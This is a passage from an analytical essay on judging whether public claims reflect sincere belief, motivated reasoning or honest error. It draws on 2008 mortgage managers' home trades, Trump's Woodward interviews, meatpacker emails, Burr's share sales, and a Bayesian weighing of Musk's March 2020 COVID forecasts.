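The test relies on the stated reasons being the real ones, but people often work out their reasons after they decide. Fauci and Adams each explained their words about four months later, when they knew which parts of their advice now looked wrong. Their accounts may be accurate, but an explanation first given in answer to critics is weaker evidence than a note written before the decision. Published papers have a similar weakness, because authors usually write the justification last and reviewers help them improve it.

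Able people may also be better at finding respectable reasons for a double standard, although Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that this makes them more biased. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* describes research by Kahan and colleagues in which the most reflective liberals and conservatives disagreed most about climate change, as one would expect if they used their skill to defend their side. However, *Reasoning about climate change* cites work in which the link between mental sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers controlled for what people already believed. On this view, reflective people simply rely more on their prior beliefs.

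Almost every early study of COVID-19 had real faults, so a skilled critic could find some in any study they didn't welcome. Each criticism might be correct, but the critic would still be biased if they overlooked similar faults in studies they liked. Hutmacher and colleagues observe that there is no correct number of strengths and weaknesses to list for an argument. An assessor can therefore learn little from a long list of faults without comparing it with what the same critic wrote about a welcome study.

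For the same reason, finding no double standard is only mildly reassuring. Suppose that 30% of biased experts show a visible double standard in their published reasons, and that 10% of unbiased experts appear to. Finding one would then triple the odds of bias, as finding a large, specific stake did, but finding none would lower a 20% probability of bias only to 16%.

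## Comparing public claims with private words and costly acts

An assessor can check every reason a person gave and still not know whether the person believed them, as happened with the early statements on masks. To find out, the assessor can compare the public claim with what the person said in private, or with what they did when they stood to lose something by being wrong.

This comparison tests only whether people believe their public claims. Suppose an assessor thinks that an optimistic forecast has a 50% chance of being an honest error, a 30% chance of being motivated reasoning and a 20% chance of being insincere. The assessor then learns that the forecaster staked most of their savings on it, which an insincere forecaster would never do. This rules out insincerity and raises the other two probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5%. Their ratio is still five to three, because honest and motivated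 believers would both have staked the money.

The private remark or act must be about the same claim as the public statement and come from about the same time. Many apparent contradictions fail one of these conditions.

### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

The best model for such a comparison is a study of the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and lenders had packaged home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and when house prices collapsed, many people assumed that the staff who did this had known what was coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested that assumption by examining the staff's own property deals. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so anyone who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least not to buy more, whatever their employer rewarded them for saying at work.

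The economists drew names from the list of people registered for the industry's largest conference in early 2006, deliberately including more from the firms most associated with the crisis. They searched public records until they had the property histories of 400 people, mostly vice presidents and managing directors. They compared these with the histories of 400 equity analysts who did not cover housebuilders, and of 400 lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and place of work. The analysts were a useful comparison because bonuses were rising across finance, and people often use bonuses to buy houses.

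Cheng and colleagues reasoned that managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or avoided buying second or more expensive homes. They should also have done better in their property dealings than the other groups, and spent less on homes relative to their incomes. The table shows 2005, the year the managers bought most eagerly.

| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
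|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of a second home or moves to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sales without a replacement | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the managers made about 7 more such purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The difference between the managers and the lawyers was smaller and not statistically significant. The managers exceeded the analysts by more in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

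All three groups would also have done better by keeping the homes they had in 2000, and the managers' trades cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trades did. The managers did not spend cautiously during the boom, when the average price of their purchases rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. They did sell somewhat more homes in 2007 and 2008, but mainly after losing their jobs.

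Cheng and colleagues concluded that the average manager had not foreseen a broad housing crash. That counts against the theory that these managers sold investments they knew would fail. But the researchers say their tests cannot distinguish between reasons for being unaware, and that even someone who processed all the information rationally might not have spotted the bubble.

One result may reflect motivated reasoning. Managers whose firms issued the securities did worse with their own homes, by 6 percentage points, than managers whose firms bought them. Issuers had more reason to want the boom to last, so wishful thinking could explain the gap. But optimists may also have been more likely to take jobs at issuing firms, just as experts sort themselves between the two sides in court.

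The economists could not see the managers' whole finances, so they could have missed other ways the managers protected themselves, such as betting against housebuilders' shares. They also could not test what managers thought of the riskiest loans, because the managers did not take out such loans themselves. Emails from later lawsuits show that some people who assembled these securities privately called them garbage, but a person could think that and still expect house prices in general to hold up.

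### Trump's interviews with Bob Woodward

No comparable study exists for the leaders who played down COVID-19, but one of them, then-president Donald Trump, gave the journalist Bob Woodward a series of recorded interviews for a book published in September 2020. On 7 February, he told Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even a "strenuous" flu, according to Rev's *Donald Trump & Bob Woodward Covid Conversation Transcript* (2020). He put the difference at "5% versus 1%, and less than 1%".

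Trump sounded much calmer in public. The public radio station WUKY (2020) reported that on 10 February he told supporters in New Hampshire that, in theory, the virus "miraculously goes away" by April, when the weather warms up. The White House (2020) published a transcript of his longer remarks at a press conference on 26 February. The remarks concern two separate questions, and the recording is relevant to only one.

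| Question | To Woodward, 7 February | In public, 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| How deadly is the virus? | About five times as deadly as flu, or more: "deadly stuff" | "This is like a flu" |
| How far will it spread in the United States? | Nothing in the released recording | The 15 known cases will soon be "close to zero", though things could get "fairly substantially worse" |

Trump's two statements about how deadly the virus was contrast sharply. He might have changed his mind in the 19 days between them, but he gave no sign of having learned anything reassuring since 7 February. When a reporter at the press conference put the fatality rate at 2% to 3%, Trump answered that nobody knew exactly, and insisted that flu's fatality rate was much higher than the 0.1% the reporter had mentioned. The reporter's figure for the virus was no reason to think it resembled flu.

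The February recording does not contradict Trump's public claim about spread, because someone can sincerely believe both that a virus is deadly and that border controls will keep it out. The health officials beside him that evening also called the immediate risk low and said that containment was working. However, they expected more cases, and he would not agree that wider spread was inevitable. "Close to zero" may therefore have been insincere, wishful or mistaken, and we cannot tell which from the recording.

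On 19 March Trump told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down. I still like playing it down", and said that he did not want to create a panic. This may not be a reliable confession of insincerity, because the epidemic had plainly arrived by then, and a leader who had underestimated it might prefer to say that he had known all along and had kept people calm. An interview for a book is also partly a performance. According to Newsday, Woodward said that he had needed time to check the private remarks because "Trump says things that don't check out". WRAL's *Trump admits minimizing the virus, Woodward reports in new book* recounts that Trump also told him he did not recall his national security adviser warning him on 28 January that the virus would be the biggest security threat of his presidency. The February recording is better evidence than the March one because Trump could not yet have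 been explaining away a failure.

At a press conference on 10 September 2020, Trump said "I didn't lie" and explained that he had wanted to show confidence and strength (Rev, *Trump Press Conference 9/10*). He said a leader should not "jump up and down" predicting death. He also said that everyone had known the virus was airborne, and that Woodward would have gone to the authorities at once if he had thought the remarks were bad. He cited his early restrictions on travel from China as proof that he had taken the virus seriously. He called flu a serious illness too, which would make his comparison of the virus to flu less dismissive than it sounded.

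The travel restrictions support the view that he took the virus seriously in early February, which makes his public remarks about flu harder to explain as a sincere mistake. His stated reason, avoiding panic, is a reason to say less than one believes. Whether or not that reason was a good one, the record on deadliness favours insincerity over honest error or motivated reasoning. His forecasts of how far the virus would spread could still reflect any of the three.

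### The meatpackers' messages

Companies leave far more private records than presidents do. In May 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a US House panel led by the Democrat Jim Clyburn, published *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!*, a staff report on how the meat industry behaved in the first year of the pandemic. At least 59,000 workers at five large companies caught the virus in that year, and 269 died. The subcommittee's staff reviewed more than 151,000 pages of documents, many of them internal emails. They accused the industry of knowing that its plants were dangerous and of inventing a meat shortage to keep them open.

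There is strong evidence that companies received warnings about the plants. On 18 April 2020 a doctor near a JBS plant in Cactus, Texas, wrote to a JBS executive that every COVID-19 patient in the hospital either worked at the plant or was related to someone who did. The doctor warned that employees "will get sick and may die" if the plant stayed open. On the same day an industry representative wrote that when plants tested groups of workers, 40% to 50% could test positive, even among people without symptoms. Anyone who had read these messages could hardly have believed that ordinary working conditions were safe.

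People can still receive a warning without believing it, and several other messages are ambiguous. On 7 April a representative doubted that Smithfield, a pork producer, could give a media tour about worker safety when filming inside "wouldn't be safe". He may have meant that the plant was dangerous, or only that nobody should bring in a camera crew during an epidemic. Two days later another representative advised a colleague that, if asked whether plants were safe, they should talk about "why we are doing what we are doing, not how". That is evasive, but people also evade questions when they don't know the answer.

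The Select Subcommittee treated the companies' request for protection from lawsuits as an implicit admission of danger. But a company that thought its plants were safe would have wanted the same protection, because workers could catch the virus elsewhere and sue anyway. The exchange that gave the Subcommittee's report its title is, if anything, evidence of sincerity. In May an executive at Koch Foods, a poultry company, told a lobbyist that checking workers' temperatures was "all we should be doing". The lobbyist replied with the line about getting rid of health departments. If the executive meant that temperature checks were enough, he was badly wrong, but he said so in private.

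The claim about a shortage allows a clearer comparison. On 12 April 2020, Smithfield's chief executive, Ken Sullivan, said publicly that closing one plant was pushing the country "perilously close to the edge" in its meat supply. Three days later, the company asked industry representatives to say that there was plenty of meat, enough to export, and it was telling foreign buyers the same. Industry representatives complained among themselves that Sullivan was "intentionally scaring people".

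Both statements could have been true, because there might have been enough meat that week and too little a month later if plants kept closing. The Select Subcommittee called the fear of a shortage baseless, citing 622 million pounds of frozen pork in storage at the end of March and an expert's projection that this could have kept shops supplied for almost 14 months. But 622 million pounds is less than two pounds for each American, or about two ounces a month for 14 months. The projection makes sense only if the plants kept producing most of what people ate. Some did not, and meat production fell to about 60% of normal that spring, according to Funk (2022), in *Trump officials, meat companies knew workers were at risk for COVID-19*.

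It is also unclear which statement was the private one. Smithfield wanted regulators to fear a shortage and customers to expect deliveries, so it had a reason to slant what it told each of them. The representatives were well placed to judge Sullivan's warning, but their complaint does not show what Sullivan thought. An internal email or forecast from Smithfield's planners would be much better evidence. The existing record is stronger evidence that the warning was exaggerated than that it was invented.

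The industry rejected the report. Julie Anna Potts, head of its main trade group, accused the committee of using hindsight and cherry-picking data, and said companies had spent billions on protection. Smithfield's spokesman said it had spent more than $900 million and had been right to share its concerns with the government, Funk reported. JBS said it "did everything possible" to keep workers safe. The National Chicken Council said the data showed its members' efforts had worked, according to Feed Strategy. The companies had hoped Trump's order to keep plants open would shield them from lawsuits, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in a case against Tyson over deaths at an Iowa plant.

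Potts had a point about selection. If honest people write something that looks damning, as a joke or in irritation, on one page in 10,000, then 151,000 pages will contain about 15 such remarks, and staff who want to build a case will find them. An assessor would need to know how many messages on the same subject agreed with the companies' public statements. Records can also omit damning evidence, because people who expect an inquiry avoid writing things down. Career officials at the Department of Agriculture told the committee that political appointees had left "no paper trail" of their meetings with local health authorities.

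### Senator Burr's shares

Selling shares is costlier than sending an email, since a wrong guess loses money. Richard Burr, a Republican senator from North Carolina, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in early 2020. In February he and his colleague Lamar Alexander published *Coronavirus sparks same fears as SARS and MERS*, an article about the government's plans for epidemics, on the Fox News website. They wrote that the framework Congress had created meant the country was "ready to face the coronavirus today". On 13 February Burr sold more than $1.6 million of shares from an account he held with his wife, according to a court filing by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Several of the companies whose shares he sold owned hotels.

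Burr acknowledged that he had sold because of the virus and said he had relied "solely on public news reports", particularly CNBC's coverage from Asia, CKOM reported. The Justice Department investigated him for insider trading and closed the case without charges in January 2021, his lawyer told the Associated Press in a report carried by The Washington Times (2021). The SEC investigated for two more years, then ended its inquiry with "no action", Burr said in Salisbury Post's *Burr says SEC probe into trading over with ‘no action’*. Trades by several lawmakers from both parties, including Burr, caused outrage, according to OPB's *North Carolina Sen. Richard Burr under investigation again for pandemic stock sales* (2021).

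The investigators were asking where Burr got his information, so their decision not to charge him does not settle whether he believed his own article. His explanation does establish that he thought the virus could hurt share prices. He owned hotel shares, which gave him good reason to hope for the best, but he sold them, so it would be hard to accuse him of wishful thinking about the economy.

He could have sold everything and still thought that the country would probably escape a severe epidemic. Suppose that hotel shares would lose 40% in a severe epidemic and gain 5% otherwise. Selling then has a better expected result than holding if the chance of a severe epidemic is above 5/(40 + 5), or about 11%, and a cautious investor would sell at an even lower chance.

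The article was also about readiness, and a person can believe both that a government is ready for an epidemic and that the epidemic will empty the hotels. So the sale shows that Burr saw a risk his readers might have wanted to know about, but not that he disbelieved what he wrote. The contradiction would have been much stronger if he had promised in print that the economy would be fine. A study like Cheng and colleagues' could go further by comparing the trades of senators who received briefings on the virus with those of equally wealthy senators who did not.

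### Paying people to be accurate

Ordinary citizens seldom leave emails or share-trading records to examine, but researchers can offer them a reward for accuracy, which they risk losing if they give an answer they don't believe. Supporters of a party sometimes give the answer that suits it without quite believing it. If that is all they are doing, the reward should bring the two sides' answers closer together.

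In *Polarization and Public Health* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Americans to predict the number of COVID-19 cases and offered some of them, chosen at random, money for being accurate. Republicans expected fewer cases than Democrats, and the researchers found no evidence that payment narrowed the gap.

If Republicans and Democrats still give different forecasts when paid for accuracy, that suggests they believe what they say, but it doesn't show that their wishes produced those beliefs. They followed different news sources and lived in different places. Someone in a rural county with few cases who trusted a reassuring channel could have expected case numbers to stay low, whatever they wanted to be true. Thaler avoided this problem by using messages that contained no evidence, but forecasts of case numbers don't rule out this explanation.

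The size of the payment also matters. If an honest answer raises the chance of a $10 bonus by five percentage points, it is worth an average of 50 cents. Anyone who values backing their party at more than that will keep doing it, and the gap between the parties' answers will remain even if nobody quite believes their own answer.

When paying for correct answers narrows a gap, people may have stopped giving insincere answers to support their side. Or they may have thought harder because a mistake now cost them money, in which case their first answers were sincere but careless or biased. Researchers could separate these explanations by mentioning the money only after participants have read the evidence. An offer made that late, like a late demand to justify a judgement, probably does little to make people more careful, so a gap that then shrinks is more likely to have come from insincere answers.

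Executives and officials would need much larger stakes than survey participants. Even a personal wager, such as the one on case numbers that the writer Sam Harris says he made with Elon Musk, reveals little about what either person believes if the loser would not miss the money. A rich person may also accept a bad bet because refusing it would look like backing down.

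## Weighing the clues together: Elon Musk's forecasts in March 2020

Harris's story of the wager is one of several clues to why Musk made the forecasts he did in March 2020, when he ran Tesla and SpaceX. He expected the American epidemic to fade within weeks, and was badly wrong. He had a great deal of money at stake, gave reasons that anyone can check, and repeated his view in private. He also has a long record of forecasts on other subjects. These clues don't all point to the same explanation, so an assessor needs a way to combine them.

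### The combining procedure

The procedure uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, with one likelihood ratio for each clue:

odds of motivated reasoning = starting odds × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × …

The odds compare only motivated reasoning with honest error, so the assessor first uses private remarks and acts that involved personal sacrifice to estimate the chance that the person did not believe the claim. The formula then splits the remaining probability between the other two explanations.

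The starting odds come from the motive. In the earlier example, a large, specific stake raised the suspicion of bias from 20% to 43%, or odds of 3 to 4. An assessor who thinks such a stake matters somewhat more might start from even odds. Either way, the starting odds already include the motive, so the assessor cannot count it again as a clue.

The assessor then gives each clue a likelihood ratio. A clue that would be as common among people making an honest error as among motivated reasoners gets a ratio of 1, however bad it looks.

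Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent, so clues with a common cause should count as one. Suppose an assessor finds four faulty arguments and gives each a ratio of 3. The product of the ratios is 81, which turns even odds into a 99% probability of motivated reasoning. But if all four faults come from one misunderstanding of how epidemics grow, they are a single clue, and a ratio of 3 gives a probability of 75%.

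Most of these inputs are guesses, so the last step is to vary the doubtful ones and report the range of answers.

### What Musk said, and what happened

On 6 March, Musk tweeted, "The coronavirus panic is dumb." This first statement was not a forecast, because panic can be foolish even in a severe epidemic. Harris conceded this when he texted Musk to ask him to retract the tweet. Musk's later statements were more specific.

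| Date in 2020 | What Musk said | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The panic is "dumb". | Twitter |
| 7 March | People are overstating how fast the virus spreads. | Twitter |
| Some time after 6 March | The United States will not see 35,000 cases (by Harris's account). | Harris, in private |
| 13 March | The risk of dying from the virus is "vastly" smaller than that of driving home. | SpaceX staff, by email |
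| 18 March | American cases will level off within weeks and be "negligible by the end of April". | Twitter |
| 19 March | "probably close to zero new cases in US too by end of April" | Twitter |

The email and the tweet of 7 March appear in BuzzFeed News' *Elon Musk Told SpaceX Employees It’s More Likely They’ll Die*, and the tweet of 19 March in Gizmodo (2020). According to Gizmodo's later review of the prediction, the United States was recording about 20,000 new cases a day at the end of April.

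Harris described the bet in an online essay in January 2025. He wrote that he and Musk argued by text for about two hours before Musk staked $1 million, payable to charity, against a $1,000 bottle of tequila. Mediaite's *Sam Harris Says Elon Musk Reneged on $1 Million Bet* quotes the terms, which include no end date. Harris offered to raise the ceiling from 35,000 cases to 3.5 million, and Musk told him he had lost his mind. When the official figures reached 600,000 cases and 35,000 deaths, Harris texted Musk to ask whether that was more than 35,000 cases, but he says he got no answer.

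Harris is the only source for the bet, and he had fallen out with Musk and comes out of the story well. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Musk's representatives did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Musk has called Harris "mentally ill" and "an utter idiot", but does not appear to have confirmed or denied the bet in public. His tweets of 18 and 19 March make it easy to believe that he made the forecast, because a country with almost no new cases by the end of April might well have stayed below 35,000. We have only Harris's word for the size of the stake and the refusal of a higher ceiling.

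Musk's companies acted in line with his forecasts. Holmes reports in *Elon Musk keeps downplaying the severity of coronavirus* that on 18 March, Tesla was still running its car factory in Fremont, California, despite a shelter-in-place order, and that management sent workers a memo encouraging essential employees to keep coming in. After production stopped, Musk attacked lockdown orders on a call with investors and fought county officials to reopen the plant, according to The Drive. Two Tesla employees had tested positive by late March. The Washington Post later reported, from county records, about 450 cases between May and December 2020 at the plant, which had some 10,000 workers.

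Those infections may matter a great deal in judging the reopening, but they came after March, so they are not evidence of what Musk believed then. We also cannot tell from the total how many workers caught the virus at the factory.

### When would 35,000 come?

Anyone could have checked the bet in March 2020 with two numbers from a government web page. The CDC's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the U.S* (2020) gave 164 cases in its update of 7 March, counted up to the previous afternoon, which was the day of Musk's first tweet. Three days earlier, the CDC had given 80. The count had therefore doubled in about 2.9 days. Getting from 164 to 35,000 takes

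log₂(35,000 / 164) = 7.7 doublings,

and at 2.9 days each, that is 22 days. On this simple projection the count would pass 35,000 on 28 March.

Because the date of the bet is uncertain, the table repeats the calculation from later counts. It uses doubling times of three days, close to the American pace, and six days, the middle of the range in the early papers from China.

| Date of count | Cases | Doublings to 35,000 | Date passed, doubling every 3 days | Date passed, doubling every 6 days |
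|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 164 | 7.7 | 29 March | 21 April |
| 13 March | 1,700 | 4.4 | 26 March | 8 April |
| 17 March | 7,038 | 2.3 | 24 March | 31 March |

The actual count was ahead of every date in the table. The CDC's *Cases in U.S* (2020) listed 33,404 cases at 4 p.m. on 22 March, and the CDC reported 44,183 a day later. Cases rose this fast partly because wider testing was finding infections that laboratories would have missed a week earlier. *Association of Mobile Phone Location Data Indications of Travel and Stay-at-Home Mandates* later put the median doubling time of confirmed cases at 2.6 days across the states before their stay-at-home orders.

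To win, Musk needed growth to stop before the eighth doubling; a slightly slower epidemic would not have been enough. On the day of his email to SpaceX staff, a BuzzFeed News article about him projected from growth of about 30% a day that the country could have 40,000 cases within two weeks. Five days later, he predicted that cases would be negligible by the end of April.

Musk's "close to zero" is vague, but even if it is read generously as 100 new cases a day, the forecast was 200 times too low. Its signed log error is ln(100/20,000), or −5.3. British experts, who had no stake, made a much smaller error when they guessed the number of deaths in 2020, with a signed log error of −0.9 for the median guess.

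Musk was a layman on epidemics, though, and laymen with no factory to protect also made huge underestimates. In Recchia and colleagues' survey, the British public's typical guess at infections had an error of −3.2. Compared with that group, a motivated reasoner is only slightly more likely to miss as Musk did, so a likelihood ratio of 1.2 seems fair. Hardly any epidemiologists would have forecast almost no cases by May, so a ratio of 3 or more would be defensible if they were the comparison group. Musk told his staff that he was "tracking this very closely every day", which is a reason to expect more of him than of a typical survey participant.

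The statements in the table of Musk's claims all express one belief, that the epidemic would soon fade, so an assessor should count them as one failed forecast.

### Trends that count in one direction

Musk gave reasons for his forecasts, and because they are dated, we can check them for a double standard. On 7 March he complained that others were "over-extrapolating exponential growth, which is never what happens in reality", and joked that if they kept extrapolating, the virus would outweigh the known universe. He was right that no epidemic grows exponentially for ever.

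Twelve days later, he based his own forecast on "current trends". In another tweet that day, which Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Has Played An Extremely Dangerous Game* reproduces, he gave the daily growth of confirmed cases from Tuesday to Thursday as 43%, 24% and 17%. His forecast follows from these figures if the trend continues. If each day's growth rate is 70% of the previous day's, roughly the ratio between his last two figures, the total levels off about 47% above Thursday's, and by mid-April there is less than one new case a day.

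But this extrapolates from three numbers, and it has the same weakness as the White House economists' cubic curve. The CDC's count grew by an average of 37% a day between 17 and 22 March. Although Musk could not have known that on 19 March, he could have seen that three days was a short trend.

Cases could reach 35,000 after only a few more doublings, without unlimited growth. Musk might reasonably reply that growth always slows in the end, so signs of slowing deserve more trust than a curve that rises without limit, but this doesn't show that growth would slow before cases reached 35,000.

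The strongest sign of a double standard is the chart that Musk shared on 18 March as evidence that cases were levelling off. The CDC's *Cases in U.S* (2020) page of that date plots cases by the day the illness began. People who have just fallen ill have often not been tested yet, so the most recent days on such a chart show a drop even while an epidemic is growing. The CDC had marked 10–17 March on the chart with a warning that illnesses from those days might not have been reported yet. The chart also covered only 1,606 of the 7,038 known cases.

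Musk understood that diagnosis comes later than infection. On 7 March he had accused others of "conflating diagnosis date with contraction date", which he thought made the virus seem to spread faster than it did. Within eleven days, he had both cited the delay as a reason to doubt alarming figures and overlooked it when it produced a reassuring decline. He may have missed the warning or glanced at the chart in a hurry, but this is close to a reversal check on a single person, because the same technical point came up twice and accounting for it led to a welcome conclusion only once.

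### China and the list of causes of death

The word "too" in the tweet of 19 March refers to China, where new infections had fallen sharply after the government locked down whole cities. Musk's own company had felt the effects of the lockdowns. On 29 January, Tesla's finance chief, Zach Kirkhorn, told investors on a call that a government-ordered shutdown would delay production at its new Shanghai factory by a week or more, Fortune (2020) reported. Fin24 (2020), covering the same call, mentioned the quarantines on dozens of cities.

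Whether the comparison with China was fair depends on what Musk expected American governments to do. If he thought they would impose similar restrictions and that these would work, a steep fall in cases was a sensible hope. The bet's ceiling of 35,000 cases also had some basis. China had reported about 80,000 cases by 7 March, equivalent to about 19,000 in the United States after adjusting for population.

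That defence fits badly with Musk's tweet of 18 March that the panic would do more harm than the virus. If he thought the restrictions were an overreaction, he could not assume that America would get China's result without them. If he expected them to bring cases down to almost nothing, then he thought they would achieve much of what their supporters wanted. He could still have believed they would do too much harm to be justified, but that is a value judgement and a different argument from the one he made.

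Musk's other comparison was with ordinary causes of death. According to The Daily Beast's *Podcaster Reveals the Spicy Details of His Falling-Out With Elon Musk*, he replied to Harris's first text that Harris, of all people, should not be worried, and linked to a CDC page showing that COVID-19 was not among the top 100 causes of death in the country. A new disease will be missing from such a list whether or not it is about to kill many people.

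In his email of 13 March, Musk compared 36 deaths from the virus with about 36,000 a year on the roads. Unlike road deaths, deaths from the virus were growing. If they doubled every three days, they would reach 36,000 after ten doublings, or about a month. The CDC had counted 400 deaths by 22 March.

To his credit, Musk raised this objection himself. He imagined an employee asking whether the virus was growing so fast that it would soon be a leading risk to healthy people who were not old, and answered that "the trends do not support this conclusion". One reason he gave was that the media were counting "presumed" as well as confirmed cases. Including presumed cases affects the size of the count much more than its growth rate. If half of all reported cases had been false, the true number would have been one doubling behind, or about three days.

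His corrections also tended to make the epidemic look milder. In early March he argued that the fatality rate was "greatly overstated" because people with minor symptoms were not getting tests. This was a good point, which later antibody surveys supported. But it implied that wider testing would turn many uncounted infections into cases, and he was forecasting few cases. By 30 June he was arguing that the count was too high. Fox Business' *Elon Musk tweet about Bill Gates goes viral* quotes his claim that a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 17 million fake cases, a total that would require testing every American once.

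Both corrections could be right, since false positives matter more when laboratories test many healthy people. The June tweet is better evidence of how Musk dealt with a failed forecast than of what he thought in March. Mistakes of this kind could be corrected. Holmes reports that on 18 March Musk agreed with a tweet by the investor Jason Calacanis that wrongly described deaths in Italy as levelling out, and that Calacanis admitted the error when someone pointed it out. Musk did change course on ventilators. On 18 March he doubted that there was a shortage, and by 31 March he was offering to ship ventilators to hospitals free of charge.

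The short trend, the misread chart, the comparison with China and the list of causes of death could all come from a failure to think through growth and delay, which many intelligent people found hard in March 2020, so it is safest to count them as one clue. The ratio for that clue might be 3, as in the earlier example of a visible double standard. An assessor who thinks a novice would often make these mistakes with nothing at stake might lower it to 1.5.

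### What Musk had to lose, and when

Musk had had interests at stake in Shanghai for at least five weeks when he called the panic dumb. Tesla's factory there had started making cars only in late December, and a government order closed it for ten days, until 10 February. Chinese car sales fell by about 80% that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Musk is mum about coronavirus impact* (2020) adds that Tesla's shares fell 39%, from a record $917 on 19 February to $561 on 12 March.

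A large bonus depended on the price of those shares. Under a pay plan Tesla's board had offered two years earlier, Musk would receive options worth about $1 billion if the company's market value averaged at least $100 billion over both a six-month and a 30-day period. On 12 March the Los Angeles Times calculated that he could receive them by mid-April if the share price stayed above roughly $542, only 3% below that day's price. Tesla met the last condition on 6 May, when the options had a paper value of about $730 million, according to WHMI's *Tesla hits target to qualify CEO Elon Musk for big payday* (2020).

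Musk had a financial motive before he made any of these statements, so the timing test doesn't rule it out. It does rule out the quarrel over Fremont as a cause of the first statements, because the order that threatened the plant came in mid-March, after the tweets of 6 and 7 March and the email of 13 March, although he could have feared such an order sooner. By 18 March he had two more motives, to keep open a factory that the authorities wanted closed and to defend a public position.

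Musk's interests did not all favour optimism. An outbreak could also have closed Tesla's Fremont factory, and a company head who expects a long epidemic can stock up on parts and save cash. Tesla's share price gave him a reason to hope that the epidemic would be mild, and also a reason to tell investors it would be, whatever he thought.

The Shanghai closure can also support an honest explanation. Musk had watched a government shut his factory, reopen it ten days later and bring an epidemic under control within weeks. Someone with that experience but no Tesla shares could have expected the same in the United States. Because the closure gave Musk both a motive and evidence, the dates do not help distinguish motivated reasoning from honest error.

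### What a million dollars shows

At face value, the bet implies extraordinary confidence. Someone who risks $1,000,000 to win $1,000 breaks even only if the chance of winning is

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 1,000) = 99.9%.

Harris read the terms this way and took them to mean that Musk was nearly certain.

The calculation assumes that losing would have cost Musk the full million. But the money was to go to charity, and donors usually get some satisfaction from giving. If Musk valued a dollar given to charity as much as 99 cents kept, losing would have cost him the equivalent of $10,000, and he would have needed a 91% chance of winning to break even. If he would have given the million away anyway, losing would have cost him nothing, and the stakes would be no evidence of his confidence.

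Even the full $1 million was a small stake for Musk. His wealth in May 2020 was an estimated $39 billion, so the stake was like $2.56 to a person with $100,000. A bottle of tequila was worth even less to him. Someone that rich can name an absurd stake simply to emphasise how sure they feel.

Pride may have mattered more than money. In December 2026, Musk told Tesla shareholders that the company would sell a few of its driverless Cybercabs that month because of "a certain bet", and added, "I do hate losing bets". Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*, says the bet was with the YouTuber Marques Brownlee, who had promised to shave his head if Tesla sold one for $30,000 or less before 2027. If Musk also hated losing bets in 2020, offering Harris one is a sign that he expected to win. But a joking remark made more than six years later is weak evidence of how he felt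 then.

Musk's refusal of a higher ceiling is hard to interpret. A bettor who mainly wanted to win would have accepted 3.5 million, because it would have made losing far less likely. He may have felt so sure of 35,000 that the offer seemed pointless, or he may have cared more about showing certainty than about winning.

Musk's texts to Harris are better evidence of sincerity than the stake in their bet. By Harris's account, Musk took the same position in private as on Twitter, even though a private message to a friend could not support Tesla's share price or keep a factory open. His email to SpaceX staff also matched his tweets, although he had a reason to reassure people he wanted at work. An assessor might put the chance that he did not believe his forecasts at 10%. The bet does not help to separate motivated reasoning from honest error (a likelihood ratio of 1), because he would have believed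 his forecasts in either case and told Harris the same thing.

### Was Musk overconfident about everything?

A person who is overconfident about most things can be overconfident about a virus without any special motive. Hudson Labs (2026), a company that sells tools for financial research, published a scored list of Musk's predictions about Tesla. Of the 25 it lists from between February 2019 and January 2020, 20 missed, four came true and one could not be resolved.

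The record is a little less bad than that. Many of the 20 misses repeat the same mistakes, and together they cover nine subjects. Six concern self-driving cars, three the date of one battery event and three the Cybertruck, an electric pickup. One miss was also extremely close. In January 2020, Musk said that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries that year, and it delivered 499,550 despite the pandemic.

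Still, such a record is to be expected of someone who makes confident forecasts on any subject. That habit could explain the certainty of Musk's COVID-19 forecasts without motivated reasoning, though not their direction. A ratio of 0.7 would fit if 60% of people who make errors as bold as his through wishful thinking have such a record, compared with 85% of those who make them honestly.

The ratio should not be much lower, because the Tesla forecasts also served Musk's interests. All 20 misses were too favourable to the company, whose products came late, cost more, did less or sold in smaller numbers than he had said. Pure overconfidence should also produce some confident forecasts that turn out too gloomy. So the list may be a record of wishful thinking, or of targets that Musk announced to attract buyers and push his engineers without quite believing them. Forecasts on subjects in which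 he had no stake would be a much better test, ideally including some that he had reason to hope were wrong.

### From clues to a range

The clues can now go into the formula. Starting from even odds, the failed forecast gets a ratio of 1.2, the double standard 3 and the Tesla record 0.7:

1 × 1.2 × 3 × 0.7 = 2.52.

If Musk believed his forecasts, odds of 2.52 to 1 mean a 72% probability that they came from motivated reasoning rather than honest error. Allowing a 10% probability that he did not believe them leaves 64% for motivated reasoning and 26% for honest error.

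All of these inputs are an assessor's judgements. Nobody has measured how often motivated company heads misread a chart, or how often honest ones do. The table changes one input at a time to show how much the result depends on each.

| Change to the inputs | Odds | Probability of motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 72% |
| Double standard counts 1.5 instead of 3 | 1.26 | 56% |
| Starting odds of 3 to 4 | 1.89 | 65% |
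| Starting odds of 1 to 4, giving the stake no weight | 0.63 | 39% |
| Failed forecast counts 3, by comparison with epidemiologists | 6.30 | 86% |
| Tesla record counts 1, because it served an interest too | 3.60 | 78% |

An honest report would give the range of about 40% to 85%, not just the 72%. Changing two inputs at once widens the range further. For example, someone who gives the stake no weight and counts the double standard as 1.5 gets 24%.

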